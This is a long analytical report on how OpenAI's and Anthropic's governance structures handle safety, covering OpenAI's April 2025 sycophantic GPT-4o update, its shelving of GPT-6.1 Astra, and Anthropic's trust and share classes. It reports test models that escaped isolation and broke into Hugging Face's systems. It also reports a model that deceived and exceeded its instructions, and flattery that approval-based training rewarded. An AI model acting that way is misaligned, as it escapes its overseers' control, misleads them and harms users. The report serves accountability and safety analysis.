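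The SSC may be able to settle some of these cases. The rule against considering profit expressly covers "all actions and decisions" its members take in that role, so if the committee demanded a less flattering model, they would have to decide on the mission alone. But somebody has to bring the problem to the committee, and a team adjusting a model's personality may not think of it as a safety question. OpenAI has not released the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority or the contract that is supposed to give it a right of approval.

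The users might still lose even under the broad reading. The rule excludes shareholders' financial interests, but a director could argue that the extra revenue pays for research or free access that benefits humanity. It also excludes "any other interest", so the 100,000 people count only as a small part of humanity. Under the ordinary balancing duty, they would count in their own right as people the company affects. A director who sincerely believed that the other 99.9 million users were better off could approve the change under either rule.

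### The first year under the conditions

Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026. Its authors work for two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, and consider the restructuring a loss for the public. Their verdicts are more cautious than that view might suggest.

| Verdict | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
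| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 |

The review found no definite breach, but it could confirm little, because "presumed compliant" mostly means there is no public evidence either way.

The best evidence that the SSC has real power comes from Kolter, who testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had resisted. The reasons for the delays are not public, so they may have been unrelated to flattery or dependence.

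The main reason given in the review for doubting the rule against considering profit is a security failure. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and some of its monitoring had not been running on those tests. The company said the SSC would oversee the investigation, but it is not known whether the committee had heard about earlier warning signs.

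This was clearly a safety and security issue. But the rule governs directors' reasons, and they could have cared only about the mission and still supervised the tests badly, so the failure does not establish that they broke the rule. It does suggest that a committee of part-time directors can miss what engineers are doing. A gradual change in a chatbot's tone would be much easier to miss than a break-in.

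The review found no sign that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation, although it also has the power to halt a release.

The third doubtful condition is the directors' independence. Altman was the only director who worked for OpenAI, but according to the review, six of the Foundation's ten directors had commercial ties to the company or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and two directors who joined in July run banks that are OpenAI customers. A customer's chief executive may well want reliable models, but also has a reason to stay on good terms with the supplier.

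All the Foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, an overlap that OpenAI says avoids "fragmented governance". On September 9, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined only the Foundation's board. His appointment met the condition for a second director who is not on the PBC's board about six weeks before the deadline, according to the critics' scorecard *OpenAI Report Card*. Two of the Foundation's eleven directors now have no duties to the PBC's shareholders.

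The review found partial compliance with the condition on teenagers, the one that most directly affects ordinary users. OpenAI had introduced parental controls and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging deceptive practices and harm to the state's residents. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer-protection investigation. Either could have acted the same way against a company with no public purpose.

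### Musk's lawsuit and the planned listing

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later started a rival AI company. In 2024 he sued, arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable aims. In March 2025 the court refused to block the restructuring in advance. The Grunin Center reports that the judge later dismissed his breach of contract claim but allowed his fraud and unjust enrichment claims to proceed. OpenAI countersued, accusing him of harassment.

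In April 2026 Musk dropped his demand for a payment of about $100 billion and instead asked the court to reverse OpenAI's conversion to a PBC, remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and make Altman and Brockman hand their gains to the charity. He said he wanted none of the money for himself. The case went to trial that spring. In September Altman was still on both boards and the PBC was still in place, so the lawsuit had not changed who controlled OpenAI.

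OpenAI also plans to sell shares to the public. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees in August 2026 that it would be a listed company in 2027 or sooner. Ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's business dealings before that happens, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

If OpenAI listed on a national exchange, shareholders would need a $2 million stake to sue over the balancing duty, down from about $17 billion at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Investors could use the lower threshold to sue directors for giving users too much weight as easily as for giving them too little.

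Public shareholders would not automatically get a vote on who joins the board. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to create other shares that vote for directors, and the Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to weaken its own right to appoint directors. But the agreement lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N shares, and nine of its eleven members also sit on the board of the PBC, which those shares constrain.

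## The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. At the time, the nonprofit's directors still had to put the mission ahead of profit in every decision, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) already existed. OpenAI's legal form should have been most able to keep a flattering chatbot from the public then, but it didn't.

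### From a good test result to a withdrawal

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on April 29, 2025 and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on May 2. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, later described the same weeks, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

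Engineers had built many candidate versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving new versions to small groups of users and comparing the results. Users preferred the answers from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought it felt off because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI released the update after its own specialists had identified its main fault.

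OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Users complained at once. When one of them jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI said the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

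The version OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March and was also too flattering, though less so than the update it replaced. Altman said publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had this fault. OpenAI chose GG over an older version because the older one would have been worse at maths, science and coding.

### Why training on approval produces flattery

OpenAI first trains a model on a very large body of data, then on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal largely determines how the finished model behaves.

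The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that this and the other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Suppose the model writes two replies to the man who has quarrelled with his sister about caring for their mother. The candid reply asks how his sister sees it, and the flattering one tells him he is right. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10.

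| Reply | Primary signal | Users' ratings | Total if ratings count for 10% | Total if ratings count for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 6 | 5 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Flattering | 5 | 9 | 5.4 | 6.2 |

The primary signal always scores the candid reply higher. But once users' ratings count for more than 20% of the total, the flattering reply scores higher overall, and training starts to produce more replies like it, even if nobody at the company wants a flattering model.

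Users' ratings favour flattery partly because people rate a reply before they see the results of following it. A man who asks for help with a message to his sister can rate the reply seconds after reading it, before he has sent the message or heard back, and his sister can't rate it at all. Ratings work well for some other requests, such as coding, because a programmer whose code crashes will rightly press thumbs-down.

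Training also picks up preferences too slight for anyone to notice. If a compliment raised the chance of a thumbs-up from 50% to 53%, no single user would see a pattern, but over millions of ratings compliments would reliably raise the model's score. In the words of Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, such answers "exploit quirks in the human evaluators to look preferable" without being any better.

The A/B tests were a poor safeguard against flattery. They measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the product. These are close to what the training had just rewarded, and a model trained to win approval will usually do well on such measures. The testers' unease was valuable because it did not depend on those measures.

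The thumbs signal is probably not the whole explanation. OpenAI gave it as one example in an "early assessment" and thought that several changes, each harmless by itself, had combined badly. GG, released before the April update introduced the signal, was also too flattering. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models from several companies 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They tested a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, according to an earlier preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The April update therefore exaggerated a tendency that was already common.

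### What people prefer and what it does to them

A company could reasonably answer that adults are entitled to a chatbot they like. The objection to sycophancy is stronger if it also leaves the people who like it worse off, and several experiments have tested whether it does.

Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot's flattering replies with critical ones in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being someone whom Reddit readers had blamed in a dispute, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the readers. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives.

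| Flattering replies compared with critical ones | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 43% and 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 21% and 28% lower | 10% lower |

The participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Many participants described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair, so they are unlikely to have knowingly chosen comfort over honesty.

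Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their experiments, which compared a chatbot that approved of what people had done with one that disapproved, but included no neutral version. Some of the difference may therefore come from critical replies making people more apologetic. In the real conflicts, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants who did not want to apologise may have been right.

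Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot, which set out several perspectives without taking sides. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than people who had used the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing that person's perspective. This result, from 1,099 people, suggests that flattery affects a single quarrel less than the figures in the table imply.

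In their main experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to spend three weeks either talking about personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or using no chatbot. By the end, those with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They spent no less time with other people, but they rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral chatbot. That is a small difference, though it was measured after only three weeks.

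In another of their experiments, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging one more often praised its advice as objective. A company that set its default by majority choice would therefore give the other 45.4% a style they had not picked.

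*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found less harm. The researchers tested four versions of one model, ranging from one told to put accuracy first to one told to agree with the user at almost any cost. One of the four was an ordinary version with no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. Then 200 people each discussed political questions with one of the four versions, and 198 others each used one to get feedback on emails they had written.

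People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but Naveed and Fain detected no difference in the quality of the finished emails or in how often people changed their opinions. Each study had about 50 people per version, so they could easily have missed a modest difference. Flattery may well also do little damage to an email about the wrong pair of headphones, because the writer still has to ask for a refund.

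Users did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, which was already agreeable. If this holds more widely, a company gains little approval by adding flattery to a typical chatbot but loses approval by removing it. Commercial pressure would then mainly make companies reluctant to remove flattery, and that reluctance is harder to spot than a decision to add it.

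All these studies rely on what people reported, including whether they intended to use a chatbot again, which they may not have done. OpenAI's A/B test provides some evidence of behaviour, since users returned more often to HH. None of the experiments asked people weeks later whether they regretted the advice. There is therefore good evidence that people can prefer an answer that worsens their judgement of a personal conflict. The evidence is weaker on how often this happens in ordinary use, and weaker still for other tasks.

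### Who decided to release it

OpenAI says the model had good test scores and users were happy with it, but testers had subjective doubts. The company "decided to launch the model due to the positive signals from the users", and later called this the wrong decision.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. He had joined OpenAI from the technology industry in 2022 to help develop products that would make money. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley recalled that this was controversial because colleagues had previously judged their work by whether the research impressed people. By April 2025 the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

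OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the measure on the grounds that people return to a useful product. That is often true, but people may also return to a chatbot because it tells them they are brilliant, and the measure does not distinguish between the two. OpenAI had some reason to be wary of it. In a study with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the company had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely people may use chatbots more, but it does suggest that greater use is not a reliable sign that people are better off.

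Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions the nonprofit's board or the SSC, and the Times investigation doesn't report that either had a part in the decision. This doesn't prove that they were uninvolved. OpenAI wrote its accounts for users, who may not care which committee reviewed what, and little of the SSC's work is public.

Still, the review process that OpenAI describes would have given the committee little reason to step in. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and OpenAI also tested its most advanced models for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It had no release test for sycophancy, so a sycophantic personality could pass every formal check. Yet the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

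The company's legal form does not explain much of the withdrawal either. Users mocked the update in public and the company reversed it within a few days, as most consumer businesses would have done. Glaeser and Shleifer expect reputation to provide this protection, and it worked quickly because the flattery was so clumsy. It did not remove GG, whose flattery attracted fewer complaints.

### Lawsuits, safer models and a growth target

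The most serious accusations against ChatGPT concern people in distress. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began using it for schoolwork in 2024 and started talking to it about suicide in March 2025. ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions. He died by suicide in April. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death that August, and by November the company faced five such suits.

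Raine's conversations began before OpenAI released HH, so that update cannot explain all of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Readers cannot tell from this list how many of the crises would have happened anyway, or how many cases the reporters missed.

Users' families can bring such suits, but they cannot bring claims over the directors' duties. After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, and it later introduced alerts for parents whose children indicate plans to harm themselves. Other changes had begun earlier, so the suits do not explain all of the improvements.

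In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch "like we do other safety risks", even when the A/B tests looked good. That wording could matter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, because their conditions leave "safety and security" undefined. OpenAI would find it awkward to argue later that sycophancy is only a matter of style, since it has already said that sycophancy raises concerns about mental health and "emotional over-reliance".

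In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered users less, agreed with them less readily and pushed back against delusions. A comparison by the nonprofit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. After the release, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people, although the figures don't show whether ChatGPT caused their difficulties.

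Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees, writing that the safer version was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure so far. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. That month OpenAI said that ChatGPT could be friendlier again, and customers can now choose among several personalities.

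Letting people choose is reasonable, since they want different things, and a 5% target does not require anyone to bring back flattery. But in April OpenAI had promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and a count of daily users over about ten weeks is a poor measure of that. Although the new tests can stop a model that is too sycophantic, the target gives product teams a reason to make the next model as agreeable as the tests allow.

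### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for instructions.

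Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra had a commercial cost. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. This strength was closely related to the model's fault, since Jain said that it had become more persistent at finishing tasks and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The delay was short, however, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

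The reports credit OpenAI's own staff with delaying the model. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised, and Jain, who explained the decision, is an executive. The SSC may have discussed the release, but it is not known whether the SSC asked for the delay, approved it or heard about it afterwards.

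The model seems to have failed OpenAI's standard for alignment, which is roughly whether a model does what people intend and is honest about it. This standard is separate from the Preparedness Framework's thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had reported early signs that Astra might reach the critical threshold for cyberattacks, but the complaint about GPT-6.1 concerned its conduct. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, places alignment tests at the stage when only the company's staff use a model, and OpenAI says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

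Until 2025, OpenAI used its tests for deception more to track progress than to block launches. After the GPT-4o update flattered users, it promised to block launches over a list of behaviours that included deception. Sixteen months later, it shelved a model partly because of deception. The promise plausibly contributed to that decision. If so, embarrassment over a product did more to change OpenAI's release process than any known action by its directors.

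| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main fault | Flattery | Deception and exceeding its instructions |
| Evidence before release | Good scores, happy test users, uneasy testers | Poor results in alignment tests |
| Who would object to the fault | Some users, and people outside the conversation | Paying customers and OpenAI itself |
| Decision | Release, then withdrawal within days | No release |

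The comparison partly favours OpenAI, because the company gave up a planned release and had evidently learned to act on bad test results. But a business that lets a model work in its accounts and files does not want one that deceives it, so refusing to sell such a model also protects OpenAI's revenue. The Hugging Face break-in that July had given OpenAI another reason to be careful. The announcement also came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure over safety. A flattering model is a harder case, because the customers who would have to complain enjoy the flattery.

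OpenAI sets its own safety standard. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework and put the overhead of its new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. That is a large share for a company short of computing power, which suggests that it took the stricter rules seriously. But Jain's team works for Altman, and management can raise the standard when it is worried and lower it when a competitor gets ahead, unless the SSC objects.

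## Anthropic's trust, founder shares and stock market listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, but the new shareholders have very little say in who runs the company. It priced the shares at $83, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19 (Anthropic, 2026). The offering and a private sale to seven business partners together raised nearly $120 billion, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

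Anthropic's seven co-founders now hold just over half of the general shareholder vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has never been controlled by a charity, so no attorney general has set conditions for it. Its public purpose depends mainly on its founders, directors and trustees.

### Five classes of shares

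Anthropic's stated public benefit is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to go public, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
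| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The LTBT | No | Elects a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The founders need Class F shares because they own little of the company. Each has about 240 million Class A shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic has put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of its stock, into a fund for public benefit. That percentage implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, so the seven founders together own about a tenth of the company.

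If the bidder in Hart and Zingales's story of amoral drift bought every Class A and Class N share in Anthropic, including the founders' own, he would be entitled to all of the company's profits. But he would have only 49.9% of the general vote, which is not enough to elect a single director.

The split between money and votes also affects how much the people in charge lose when the company gives up revenue. If Anthropic turned down the $50 million a year from a more flattering chatbot, the founders' combined share of the loss would be about $5 million, or about $1 million once they had given away 80% of their equity, as they have pledged to do. The trust would lose nothing, whereas the OpenAI Foundation would lose $13 million if OpenAI gave up the same amount. Losing so little makes it easier for the people in charge to put users first, but it also gives them less financial reason to avoid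 an expensive mistake.

### Who can make or block four decisions

The trust's power to elect "a majority" of directors is weaker than it sounds. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that the trust alone elects three of the seven directors, and the general shareholder vote elects another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies in which one holder or group has most of the votes, as the founders do here.

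| Decision | Who can make it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a director the trust elects alone | The trust | No other shareholder |
| Replace the seventh director | The trust and the nominating committee, together | Either of them |
| Replace one of the other three directors | The founders | Nobody, if most founders agree |
| Change the stated public benefit | The board and a majority of the general vote | The board or the founders |
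| Sell the whole company | The board and a majority of the general vote | The board or the founders |
| End the trust against its wishes | The founders and employees, together | Either of them |

If the founders' three directors and the trust's three disagree about releasing a model, the seventh director decides. The trust can replace its own three directors, but that gains it no votes. Neither the trust nor the founders can replace the seventh director alone, so this person could have considerable power and little reason to please anyone.

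A change to the stated benefit would normally start with the board, because Delaware law requires directors to propose an amendment to the certificate of incorporation before shareholders vote on it. The founders' share could then decide the general vote. Changing some of the structure's protections also requires the consent of employees, through their Class E shares.

Anthropic has already reworded its purpose once. In its 2021 certificate, quoted by Willison (2026), the company promised AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". By 2024 it had changed this to humanity's long-term benefit. The new version is less specific about what counts as a benefit, and so broad that a board with different priorities would hardly need to change it.

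A sale of the company would also need approval from the board and the general vote. As at any PBC, the directors could favour a lower offer from a buyer they trusted more. The founders could block any buyer, including the directors' choice, and Class A shareholders could not force a sale even if they all wanted one.

### The power to end the trust

When Anthropic created the trust in 2023, it gave shareholders a way to overrule the trustees. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company on the design, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained the right to elect more directors.

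Anthropic did not announce the figure. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that relies on automated checks, gives it as 75% of certain voting shares before November 2025, with a second route that depended on the founders and some investors. The source is weak, but its figure is consistent with the 85% reported in 2026. Shareholders with just over 25% of the eligible votes could have protected the trust under the 75% threshold, and just over 15% would have been enough under the 85% threshold.

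Outsiders could not check much of this before the listing. On October 7, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out what they could from the certificate of incorporation in *Anthropic's corporate structure* and complained that the trust agreement was still private. The certificate allowed shareholders to convert the trust's shares into ordinary ones only if the trust consented, so any power to end the trust without its consent had to be in the unpublished agreement. On October 22, when Anthropic was already courting investors, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), still described the terms as undisclosed.

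Anthropic filed its S-1 four days later. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. That power presumably includes ending the trust. Outside investors have lost most of their influence over whether this happens, because no group of them can reach half of the general vote without the founders.

Fried and Reiter counted investors' power to end the trust as a safeguard against trustees who do too much, and Fortune (2026) called it a "kill switch". If Mowshowitz is right, that power has passed from investors who mostly want a return on their money to people who work at the company. These people are likely to care more about the company's purpose, but the trust is supposed to check their decisions.

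OpenAI's staff had no vote in November 2023 but still reversed the board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its staff a formal say in a dispute of that kind. Class E shares pay nothing, but people who work at AI companies usually own ordinary shares as well, so the share price may influence how they vote. Anthropic's staff also know far more than a pension fund does about how the company trains its models.

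### Protection from investors or control by a few founders

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that Anthropic planned founder shares to protect the company from outside pressure. Etsy's experience illustrates the case for them. Its board replaced the chief executive under pressure from investors two years after the company went public. Anthropic's shareholders could not force such a change. The company warns buyers of its Class A stock that they generally "will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders.

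Similar arrangements at other companies have not obviously hurt investors. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on American technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of very promising companies can probably demand extra votes more easily, so the votes may not have caused the difference. Good returns for shareholders also do not show that customers or the public benefited.

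The case against this arrangement is that it gives very few people a great deal of power. A majority of the continuing founders can direct the Class F share, so today four people who together own less than 6% of the company can cast 50.1% of the general vote. If only three founders remained, two would be enough. When the founders cannot agree, the Class F share follows the Class A holders' vote. The share disappears once the founders' jointly owned company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

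The trust is supposed to balance that power, but the founders helped choose its first members. Since then, the trustees have picked their own successors. They serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Frazier told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that selecting five people for such consequential decisions was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

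Both descriptions are accurate, and they are more compatible than their supporters suggest. A founder whom investors cannot remove is as free to neglect users as to protect them. While the founders care about the mission, their share may well protect it better than the trust could. The trust matters most if they stop caring about the mission, but they would then also have the strongest reason to use their veto over the seventh seat.

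Anthropic has to pay for its commitments no matter how voting power is arranged. Zinner puts its long-term commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic expects to net about $117 billion from the share sales, or about 13% of the total commitments. It will have to earn or borrow most of the rest.

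Suppliers also have some power over Anthropic that doesn't come from their shares. Broadcom sells Anthropic computing equipment, offers it loans to pay for that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4% after the offering, before a small dilution. Neither has a general vote, but suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a payment. These suppliers resemble the "superstakeholders" in the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, which can hurt a company by withholding what it needs. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier has used its contract to pressure Anthropic.

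### What the trust has done with its power

The trust's clearest known actions are its appointments. On April 14, 2026, it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, and Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority. On May 22, one of those directors, Jay Kreps, stepped down. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who follows the trust, notes that this left three directors appointed by the trust and three others.

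The majority had lasted 38 days. On October 7 the seat was still empty, and under the certificate then in force, the chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. So for more than four months, Dario Amodei and the two other directors elected by shareholders could have won a vote against all three of the trust's directors. There is no sign that they did. But an independent body whose main power is to fill board seats should fill them faster.

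The trust may also have influenced products. In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos, then its most capable model, and later gave it only to selected users. The trust reportedly helped limit the release. The trustees' advice is not public, so they may have changed the decision or merely agreed with it. In a letter to investors, the founders describe the decision as the company's own choice, which meant "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors", according to Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*.

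Under the certificate in force before the listing, Anthropic had to warn the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently powerful model to someone else. The warning gave trustees time to speak to the directors they had elected, who could then object, but it did not let the trustees stop the step themselves.

Anthropic said when it set up the trust that the trustees would have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. One of the first was Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. The membership now looks quite different:

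- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director at the charity evaluator GiveWell.
- Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, the Center for a New American Security.
- Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a physicist at Harvard who advises the government on national security.

The fifth trustee position was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, in January, but he was no longer a trustee by October.

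Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks designed for good governance rather than AI safety. Kingston made a similar complaint before Stubbs joined, although he noted that Bernanke had endorsed a book about the danger of superintelligent AI. None of the four trustees is known for work on consumer protection, psychology or children's use of technology. Shah's time at GiveWell may be the most relevant experience for ordinary users, because evaluating charities means asking whether people are better off rather than how many were served.

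Anthropic's trustees have mostly chosen directors from the top ranks of large companies. Reed Hastings, for example, co-founded Netflix.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in early 2026 is the best evidence that it will give up money for people who are not its customers. Its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons protect people who have no contract with the company and mostly would not know that someone had used its model on them.

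Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, responded by sanctioning the company under two supply-chain laws, as *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports. The sanctions threatened more than one contract because other businesses that work with the military also buy Anthropic's models. On August 27 a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to the timeline in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The ruling reduced the harm to Anthropic from refusing, but its leaders could not have counted on that outcome in the spring.

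The law professors Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg credit Anthropic's structure in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026). They contrast two kinds of business under nonprofit control. Anthropic's business is supposed to carry out the mission, and the trust exists to govern that business. OpenAI's business increasingly earns money that its parent foundation can spend on good causes. OpenAI can therefore present a military contract as a way to pay for medical research, while Anthropic cannot.

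This distinction is useful and matches a difference in ownership, since the trust has no stake and the Foundation has 26%. It may be less clear now that Anthropic has set up its public benefit fund, whose shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Anthropic, too, could now say that a profitable contract helps charity.

Eldar and Ørberg's explanation has a larger problem with timing. The trust's appointees did not become a majority of the board until April, after the refusal, so the trust could not have imposed the refusal on an unwilling board. The trust is not known to have asked for it either. The simplest explanation is that the founders believed in the restrictions and nobody could overrule them. The founders had also chosen the company's structure, which makes it hard to separate the structure's effect from their own, as with the caring founders who turn their companies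 into benefit corporations.

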